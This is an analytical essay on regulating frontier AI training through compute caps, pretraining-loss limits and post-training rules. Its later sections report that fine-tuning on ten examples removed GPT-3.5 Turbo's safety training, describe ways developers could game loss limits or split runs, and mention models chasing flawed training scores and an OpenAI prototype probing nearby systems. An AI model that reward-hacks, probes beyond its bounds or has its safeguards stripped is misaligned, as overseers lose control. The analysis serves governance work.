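President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American rule of this kind. It required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found. It did not limit training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted the same threshold.

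Of the four, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop a training run. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would send an international agency its training code and an estimate of the compute, and would let the agency's staff look at the data under supervision. The developer could go ahead if the agency neither answered nor asked for more time within 30 days. During the run, inspectors could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and could order a pause if they saw worrying abilities. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP unless two thirds of its executive council voted for an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

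Scher and colleagues note that the ceiling of 10^24 is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025 (about 4 × 10^24), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

If the cap applies to each run, a developer could also train to just below it, stop, and call the next stretch a new run. California avoids this by adding later training to the total. The treaty caps post-training separately at 10^23 FLOP, so a second stretch could be at most a tenth the size of the first. Inspectors would still need to watch for further stretches after the second.

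### Why a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a government caps training at C FLOP, and better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by g every year. After t years, a run at the cap produces a model as capable as this much compute would have produced at the start:

C × g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates g at about 6. At that rate, two years after a government set a fixed cap, developers could stay under it and train models that would have needed 36 times as much compute when it was set. The treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would then be equivalent to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the European threshold. To hold capability steady, the government would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would have to look for groups of 28 H100s running for a month instead of groups of a thousand.

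Nobody can observe g directly, and the estimates differ. One method starts from a scaling law, a formula that describes how the pretraining loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The other letters stand for constants that researchers fit to data from many models. A bigger model shrinks the second term and more text shrinks the third, each with diminishing returns. E is the loss that remains however large the model or dataset, because some text is unpredictable. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses this law to separate the gains from larger N and D from the gains from newer methods at the same N and D. It cites earlier work in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. Scher and colleagues assume g is 3.

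With g at 3, the cap loosens ninefold in two years instead of 36-fold. That is a big difference to a government deciding how often to revise the cap, but the cap loosens either way. The value of g hardly matters for the two models just above the treaty's ceiling. A developer could match gpt-oss-120B within the ceiling by the middle of 2026, about eleven months after the model's release, if the gain is sixfold a year, and by early 2027 if it is threefold.

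A better reason to hope for slower erosion comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which tested many of the past decade's improvements on small models and could account for only a small part of the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If future improvements are like that, a developer held to 10^24 FLOP will gain less from them than one training at 10^27. But this evidence covers only the years up to 2023, and a developer under a cap would look specifically for improvements that work at small scale.

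### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading models took. Kaplan then disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

Most of those models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold. The law still covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained even one model above 10^26, so it would still have to report incidents. But the threshold was supposed to identify frontier models, and by this evidence it misses many of them. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably catches more, though Anthropic says that many of its models used “considerably less” than 10^26.

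backslashN sees worse news here for international agreements. One plan for a slowdown would let researchers publish their improvements in method, on the assumption that inspectors watch every data centre large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes much less compute than the plan's designers thought, an unmonitored data centre may soon be large enough, or may be already. A commenter on the post draws the conclusion that secret projects are easier than the designers assumed, and so a pause can't last as long.

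Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind, answers in the same discussion that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Kaplan said "most", so the strongest models may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took around 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods new in 2026 would reduce this to about 10^26. Nesov is an outsider, whose previous guesses were among those that turned out too high.

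These estimates are still good enough to show what the treaty's ceiling would achieve. At 10^24 FLOP, it is a hundred times lower than the compute Nesov thinks a developer would now need for a model like Fable 5.0. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would close that gap in about two and a half years, and a threefold gain in a little over four. A cap that low would therefore delay such a model by a few years, unless governments kept lowering it or also slowed the research that makes training more efficient. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not delay it at all.

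Numerical precision also complicates limits measured in FLOP, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. According to Nesov, older chips run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. An inspector who knows only how many chips a data centre used and for how long could therefore misjudge the FLOP by a factor of four. A law that counts operations without specifying their precision also counts a less precise multiplication as the same amount of training as a more precise one.

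Compute is still a useful thing to restrict. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The largest runs are also still enormous, because developers use better methods to build stronger models as well as to save money. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy nearly half a million H100s for three months, a cluster too large to hide in a warehouse.

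### Training spread over many sites

A compute threshold applies to the total compute of a training run, wherever the chips are. In practice, authorities find large runs by finding large groups of chips, which works less well if a developer can split the training of one model across many small sites.

For a long time the obstacle was communication. In the usual method, each group of chips processes different text, calculates how it would change the weights, and shares those changes with all the other groups before any of them starts the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, the changes come to 20 gigabytes per step. Sending that much data is quick inside a data centre but takes 160 seconds over an internet connection of one gigabit a second, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

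Douillard and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, got around this by letting each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combined their results. With eight sites, the final model was as good as one trained in the ordinary way, and the sites exchanged 500 times less data. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the formula given earlier, that is 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run in which volunteers joined over the internet and trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and almost half of what the draft treaty would allow anyone.

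Even the larger of these two runs is around 200 times smaller than 10^26 FLOP, so runs like them don't yet threaten a limit aimed at the frontier. They matter more for the treaty, which would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. One group of 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but twenty groups working together would need three months. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at $500,000, so the hardware for twenty groups would cost about $10 million. Memory is somewhat of a constraint, because training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter and each group could therefore hold a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. Communication delays would also mean that a few more groups were needed to finish in three months.

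The run would be just as illegal as one in a single building, but the authorities would have to find it by other means, such as chip sales, internet traffic or an informant. If the permitted group were lowered from 16 chips to four, the developer could partly offset the change by renting more rooms, although each room could then hold only a smaller model. Limits on who can own chips would be more effective, but they would also affect many people who never train anything large.

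### Limiting loss instead

A limit on loss would directly address the erosion of compute caps. If a developer finds a method that gets twice as much from the same chips, the finished model's loss falls even though the compute used is unchanged. Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes someone at METR who prefers limiting loss for that reason. Pachocki proposed a loss limit in November 2026 and, for the first time, published the losses of OpenAI's own models. He acknowledged that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

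OpenAI publishes the loss as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm described earlier, and measures it before post-training on part of the company's private code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, explains that OpenAI uses this code because it has never been on the internet, so a model can't do well by having memorised it.

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, reports a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o from 2024, 0.902 for the later o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. At its loss, GPT-4o assigns the correct token a probability of about 40% on average (a geometric mean), while a model with a loss of 0.69 would assign it 50%. Small differences in loss add up over a long text. Over a thousand tokens, a model at 0.876 assigns the real text a probability about a trillion times higher than a model at 0.904 does.

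The recent trend surprised people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. It dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 on. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published models for METR by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about fifteen months at the new one.

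The second line covers less than a year and only a few models, so the factor of seven could easily change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the drop is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the whole drop, and it would be odd for an artefact to appear suddenly in 2026 if the text stayed the same.

The models apparently didn't become more capable seven times as fast. Two indexes that combine many tests of ability show no comparable break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer. A model with better pretraining may therefore have less of an advantage on tests where others can reason at length. METR calls this a hypothesis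 and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. For a regulator, the gap between loss and measured capability means that a fall of 0.05 in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in danger.

### What Pachocki proposes

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects “further transformative capabilities” when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks current tests may miss them. He also expects models to notice more often when they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, “based on perplexity and other measurements”, and stay above it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

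Earlier research gives some support to the idea that loss is a better guide than compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss performed about equally well, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This fits Pachocki's worry about a window in which new abilities appear. But the paper compared pretrained models. After reinforcement learning, models with the same loss can differ greatly, as GPT-4o and o3 do.

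A loss limit can work during a run as well as after it, because the loss falls gradually and a developer can test a checkpoint every few days and stop before reaching the limit. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and OpenAI's staff said in the GPT-4.5 discussion that it falls predictably as a run gets bigger. A developer could therefore tell a regulator beforehand what final loss it expects. The regulator would have to trust the developer more than it would with a compute limit, because it can count chips from outside but needs access to the model to measure the loss.

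### Comparing developers

The most immediate problem with limiting loss is that loss depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed loss limit than they are.

Two models could assign the same probability to a 400-character passage, with a negative logarithm of 90, and still have different losses per token. If one developer's software cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 130, the losses are 0.90 and 0.69. Only one of the models is then inside Pachocki's window, even though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by characters solves the problem, since 90/400 is 0.225 for both. Defenders of the proposal replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment is easy and that nobody had yet proposed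 a specific rule. The arithmetic supports them, though Davidmanheim has a point that OpenAI should have put the adjustment in the proposal instead of leaving competitors to ask for it.

The same effect may distort OpenAI's curve. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens that are each harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look slightly worse than it is, and the graph would hide some progress after 2023. This wouldn't explain the fall since February 2026, because the tokenizer changed long before then.

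Developers would also need to be tested on the same text. Each now tests on its own code, and Kaplan's view, as reported by oaoage, is that outsiders can therefore compare only how steeply the loss curves fall, not the numbers themselves. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could assemble a shared test set without much trouble. The test set would have to be secret so that developers couldn't train on it, and new so that models wouldn't already have seen it.

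Ord objected that newer models get more training on code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 open-weight models on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other data, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for the tokenizers. The three sets of results agreed closely. The choice of text made no real difference to his main estimate, that a cap on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress because post-training would continue. Closed frontier models could behave differently, but an outsider with access to the weights can make the same comparison.

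### Gaming the measure

A developer who wants to train past the limit has a reason to make the loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could surely be very capable, but it gives Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, the model's loss is infinite on any test text that contains a Z.

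That would be easy to detect, but a developer could raise the loss in subtler ways. Suppose a model's loss must be at least 0.70 and the developer's model has a loss of 0.66. The developer adds code that multiplies every probability by 0.95 and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over all the tokens in the vocabulary. The loss rises by about 0.05, to 0.71, so the model seems to comply. But the most likely token at each position hasn't changed, so a program that always picks it will write exactly the same text as before.

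An auditor who reads the code would find this trick quickly. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities a developer has hidden. They worry more about cases where nobody can say what counts as cheating. A company might, for good technical reasons, train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill gaps in the middle of a text. It might also add data that makes ordinary prediction worse in a way that brief retraining can't undo. Kaplan also worries that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing how it arranges the training or formats the test.

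They answer that the first version of the standard needn't be perfect. People would probably notice egregious gaming, and the developers could then amend the rule. This seems right for a voluntary agreement among a few companies that watch each other closely and often lose staff to each other. It's less convincing for an international treaty, where each amendment needs negotiation and a state may refuse to let foreign auditors read its training code. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is easy to raise the loss while hardly harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures of ability are easier to fake. Making a model deliberately fail an exam is far easier than making it bad at predicting text.

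### Where to put the limit

No theory connects a loss of 0.70 with a particular ability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Du and colleagues did not predict this either, since they identified the levels after the abilities had appeared. Pachocki himself lists as problems that loss is far removed from practical tests and that its floor, the E in the scaling law, is unknown. A limit of 0.70 would stop developers near the end of what pretraining can do if the floor is 0.65, but with most of it still ahead if the floor is 0.30.

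Larsen and colleagues aren't troubled by this, since they believe developers should slow down now in any case. They analyse a simple version of the rule, in which nobody trains a model to a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. This version doesn't require knowing where the danger begins. But their reply is circular to someone who doesn't already share their view of the danger, and who will want some evidence that a model with a loss of 0.70 is more dangerous than one with a loss of 0.75.

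Lifting the limit could be harder still. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone can soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue, even if it is. Pachocki's milestone, a better way to monitor models, is more modest, but he doesn't say who would decide whether a company has reached it. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal only if there is a reasonable adjudicator. They conclude that it would be good, but not as good as other proposals, and would like it much better if it also limited improvements in method, since unused improvements would otherwise pile up.

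Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve too, but argues that a complete system has to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a limit, including that it pushes developers towards reinforcement learning. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine several measures: general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to know before a run begins. A sensible rule would probably use compute to decide who must report, loss to track the run, and tests of ability to decide what happens next.

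### Anthropic's delay

The clearest recent example of a restriction on pretraining is voluntary and uses none of these numbers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models and needed time to improve both, especially the protection of the weights. No incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

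Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay matters in that race, but it is small relative to how fast the technology improves. At a sixfold yearly gain, methods improve by about 23% in six weeks, so Anthropic can get correspondingly more from the same chips when the run starts. The model will arrive later but may well be stronger than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

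A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that after such a public statement, somebody inside would probably speak up about any pretence. Outsiders can't easily tell, since they don't know when the run would otherwise have begun, and the announcement leaves the company free to use the chips for something else. The evaluators Anthropic has let into the company are best placed to check.

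*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that contains the announcement, calls for legislation to make such restraint general. Its five principles include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and a slower pace at the frontier. The mechanism, as quoted by ABC News, is “blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds” unless safety and security have improved to match. Blocking deployment is straightforward because the model already exists and can be tested. To block pretraining, the government would have to act on a forecast of the model's capabilities, and the best forecasts currently come from compute and loss.

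## Restricting post-training

A ban on pretraining would still let developers improve existing models by post-training them. Post-training can add abilities, and it can install or remove safeguards. The procedure is much the same in each case, so an inspector who knows only that chips are adjusting a model's weights can't tell whether the model is becoming safer or more dangerous.

Adding capabilities can take far more compute than removing safeguards, though. Teaching a large model to reason through hard problems can take weeks on hundreds of chips. Suppose someone trains the example model of 100 billion parameters to stop refusing dangerous requests, using three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. That is 1.5 million tokens, or 9 × 10^17 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in under two and a half minutes. Any compute limit low enough to prevent this would forbid nearly all machine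 learning. Limits on post-training compute can therefore slow the growth of capability, but protecting safeguards requires other rules.

### How much capability post-training adds

The best public evidence is a comparison that Kaplan published in December 2026. It lists the pretraining loss of several models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

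| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

Scores rose 10.5 points across the three Sonnets released between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 16 points a year, with no visible improvement in pretraining. Epoch AI's trend for the industry's best models is 16.6 points a year. The two versions of the index may not match exactly, but Anthropic seems to have kept pace with the frontier for those eight months through changes made after pretraining.

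o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give “a lower bound on model capabilities” but no upper bound.

This is a comparison of finished products rather than an experiment, so the score differences reflect everything that changed after pretraining. The o1 and o3 models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute on every query. Reinforcement learning still accounts for much of the gain, because letting GPT-4o write for longer doesn't turn it into o3. Neither company has published the post-training compute of these models, so outsiders can't work out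 how many points a given amount of it adds.

Ivanov uses a broader sample, the 19 open-weight reasoning models mentioned earlier, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula based on a model's loss and release date predicted the capability scores well. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. By this estimate, about half of the progress came from outside pretraining, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. This timing is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the other two comparisons.

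In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing AI laws largely on the assumption that more advanced models come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods.

### What post-training costs

Published costs of post-training vary widely. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues made a reasoning model called *s1* by fine-tuning a downloaded 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with worked solutions. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The solutions came from a stronger model, so the cost was low partly because of what that model's developer had already spent.

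The Chinese company DeepSeek published the costs of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. Post-training took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 started from, had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, so post-training added around 5%. MiniMax, another Chinese company, ran reinforcement learning for its M1 model on 512 H800s for three weeks in 2025, which cost about $535,000.

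| Post-training run | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (2025) | 7 | 1 × 10^19 | 1/10,000 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters (2026) | 576 | 8 × 10^20 | 1/120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 times |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | 258,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 times |

The last column uses the draft treaty's cap on post-training. The estimates for R1 and M1 are probably too high, possibly by a factor of two, because chips run less efficiently when generating rollouts than when training.

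Frontier companies use far more compute for post-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. There are no comparable figures for the leading models of 2026. Most of Anthropic's took under 10^26 FLOP in total, so their post-training took less than that, but its share of the total is unknown.

Post-training can cost almost nothing or as much as pretraining, and its cost is a poor guide to how much it changes a model. DeepSeek's R1 became famous for abilities that V3 lacked, and DeepSeek reported that the post-training that added them cost about $294,000.

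### Caps, ratios and totals

Legislators who want to limit post-training by compute disagree about what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a dispute over whether a threshold should cover only pretraining or also post-training and even inference. Most proposed international agreements set no separate limit on post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

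Scher and colleagues chose that cap with existing models in mind. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. They reason that governments can't stop people from using these public models but can stop large modifications to them. The treaty therefore counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a developer gains nothing by calling it "continued pretraining".

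Post-training that uses between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would be legal under supervision. The treaty's November 2025 version requires inspectors from both the United States and China to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. That list may matter more than the cap, because a new reinforcement learning method could get much more from the same compute, but developers could not use it in a supervised run until the treaty's technical body had approved it.

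The cap of 10^23 FLOP allows a lot of training. Generating a token and training on it takes 8 FLOP per parameter, so the example model could generate and train on 125 billion tokens, or 12.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The *PriFT* runs used only about 200,000 attempts, on much smaller models.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how a developer could fit under the treaty's cap. Of the 147,000 GPU-hours, 101,000 went on R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor trained purely by reinforcement learning, and 41,000 on R1 itself. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero and 6 × 10^22 for R1. The cap applies to each run, so training R1 would have been legal, but training R1-Zero probably would not. If the developer had wasted less compute or split the R1-Zero experiment into two runs, both might have been legal. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to a model's total post-training,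 and someone would have to record each model's history.

The European Commission uses a ratio. Its guidelines of July 2025 explain when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act. This happens if

modification FLOP > ⅓ × original training FLOP

A company that modifies the example model, which was trained with 10^25 FLOP, would cross the line if it used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the modification. If the company can't find out how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is also 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

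That is 33 times the treaty's cap and more than the treaty would allow for pretraining. If an outside company had turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, it would have used about 5% of the original compute and taken on no duties as a developer, even though the model became much more capable. The ratio is also bad for safety because it lets anyone modify a model more before the rule applies if the original is more powerful. Several companies could each add 30% in turn without any of them reaching the threshold. The Commission wanted to decide who should write the documentation for a modified model and to spare small firms that adapt a chatbot for their customers. The rule does this reasonably well, but it was never meant to limit capability.

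The AI Act and California's SB 53 avoid the problem for the original developer by adding up the compute from all stages. Nobody then has to decide where pretraining ends, and a company can't escape the rules by moving compute from one stage to another. A total is the best basis for reporting duties. Under a hard cap on the total, though, a developer that has used up its allowance on pretraining has none left for correcting the model. A threshold on the total would also barely distinguish between the models compared above if o3 took only moderately more compute than GPT-4o.

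### Sixteen chips for a year

At 40% utilisation, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unregistered perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so:

6.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is twice the cap on post-training. Someone with a legal, unregistered cluster could reach the cap in six months and then exceed it, and inspectors would have no reason to visit.

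The gap is wider under Scher and colleagues' more generous assumptions about the chips, which are the faster 8-bit format and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, the post-training cap in 73 days, and about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The faster format helps a developer who is ignoring the law but not one trying to stay within it, because the treaty counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total.

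They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a cluster that size would need two years to reach the pretraining cap, which they call somewhat impractical. They don't make the same comparison for post-training, where the cap is ten times lower. They mention that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, but on their assumptions eight chips would still exceed the post-training cap, supplying 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. The limit would have to be three chips to keep a year's work below that cap.

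Memory limits offer some protection, since 16 H100s can fully retrain a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. But a common technique, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. This takes little more memory than running the model, so the same chips can fine-tune much larger models.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites than pretraining, because the machines that generate rollouts don't have to communicate with each other. They receive the latest weights and send back text. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025 with computers in many places. A few people cooperating with one legal cluster each could do the same.

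The cap would still stop a company from openly spending 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which is probably the scale at which frontier developers work. But regulators would have no way to detect a small, secret project that broke the cap, and such a project could get about as far as DeepSeek did with R1.

### When the developer keeps the weights

With a closed model, only the developer can post-train it, apart from customers of its fine-tuning service and anyone who steals the weights.

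In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The weights never leave the developer's servers, but the customer's examples can undo the model's safety training. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the model's refusals somewhat, so a customer may weaken them by accident.

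Besides screening the uploaded examples, a developer therefore has to test the altered copy before the customer can use it and monitor the requests afterwards. A government could require all of this, along with checks on who the customers are, or could forbid fine-tuning services for the most capable models. Few people would miss these services, because customers can get much of the benefit by putting instructions and documents in the prompt.

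Theft is harder to guard against. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of model-weight security as only medium, meaning it needs significant work before governments could rely on it. A thief who gets the weights can do everything that someone with a copy of an open-weight model can.

That leaves the developer's own post-training, which adds the most capability. Here a government can send inspectors to examine more than the amount of compute. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. Kaplan warns that if the scoring in even one of them is flawed, intense training can amplify misbehaviour and make the model chase scores. He links some recent incidents to faulty environments. OpenAI's prototype developed its habit of probing nearby systems in a similar way.

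A badly designed training environment can cause harm even in a small run, which a compute cap would not prevent. Inspectors could instead check whether the developer reviews its environments, reads what the model writes during rollouts, and stops training when it finds cheating that the scoring rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this. A legal duty would extend these practices to companies that don't follow them, and would stay effective longer than a FLOP limit as methods improve.

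### When the weights are public

Thousands of people fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary reasons, such as adapting one to a language or a company's documents, and a person removing safeguards uses the same software. The changes are also easy to share, because low-rank adaptation can store them in a file less than a hundredth the size of the model, which other people can add to their own copies.

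After a model's weights are published, a government can punish people who distribute dangerous modified versions and require hosting platforms to remove those versions. This would make them harder to find, which helps because most people won't search hard. It wouldn't stop someone from downloading the original model and retraining it at home.

The remaining options apply before a model is published. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting the release of open models. The obstacles are political and commercial, and one country's ban on publication doesn't bind developers elsewhere. For example, a California law would not have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3.

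A milder rule would require developers to find out how dangerous others could make a model by post-training it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Acting as an attacker would, its researchers post-trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even this version fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI did not rate as highly dangerous, and the company went ahead with the release. This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting refusals, because further post-training removes the refusals first. But a method that someone invents a year later may get more capability out of the same weights.

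Barnett and colleagues also list chips that can run models but not train them efficiently, and rate their readiness as medium. Such chips would let people keep using open-weight models without being able to retrain them. The idea is attractive for future chips, but it would not affect the millions already in use. A developer could also generate rollouts on the restricted chips and update the weights on a few ordinary ones.

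### Models that resist harmful fine-tuning

It would be better if fine-tuning couldn't teach a model dangerous skills. Researchers have tried to make models with this property that people can still download, use, and perhaps adapt for harmless purposes.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) tests one approach, which repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on hazardous material and adjusts the starting weights to make the simulated attacks less effective. In the paper's tests, the resulting models resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning but lost some general ability.

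Another group, led by Qi, tested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up often broke the safeguards. In some cases, changing the random seed was enough. Before releasing a model, the defender has to anticipate all the variations an attacker could later try in private.

Another approach tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during pretraining, so that fine-tuning cannot recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models performed normally on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood.

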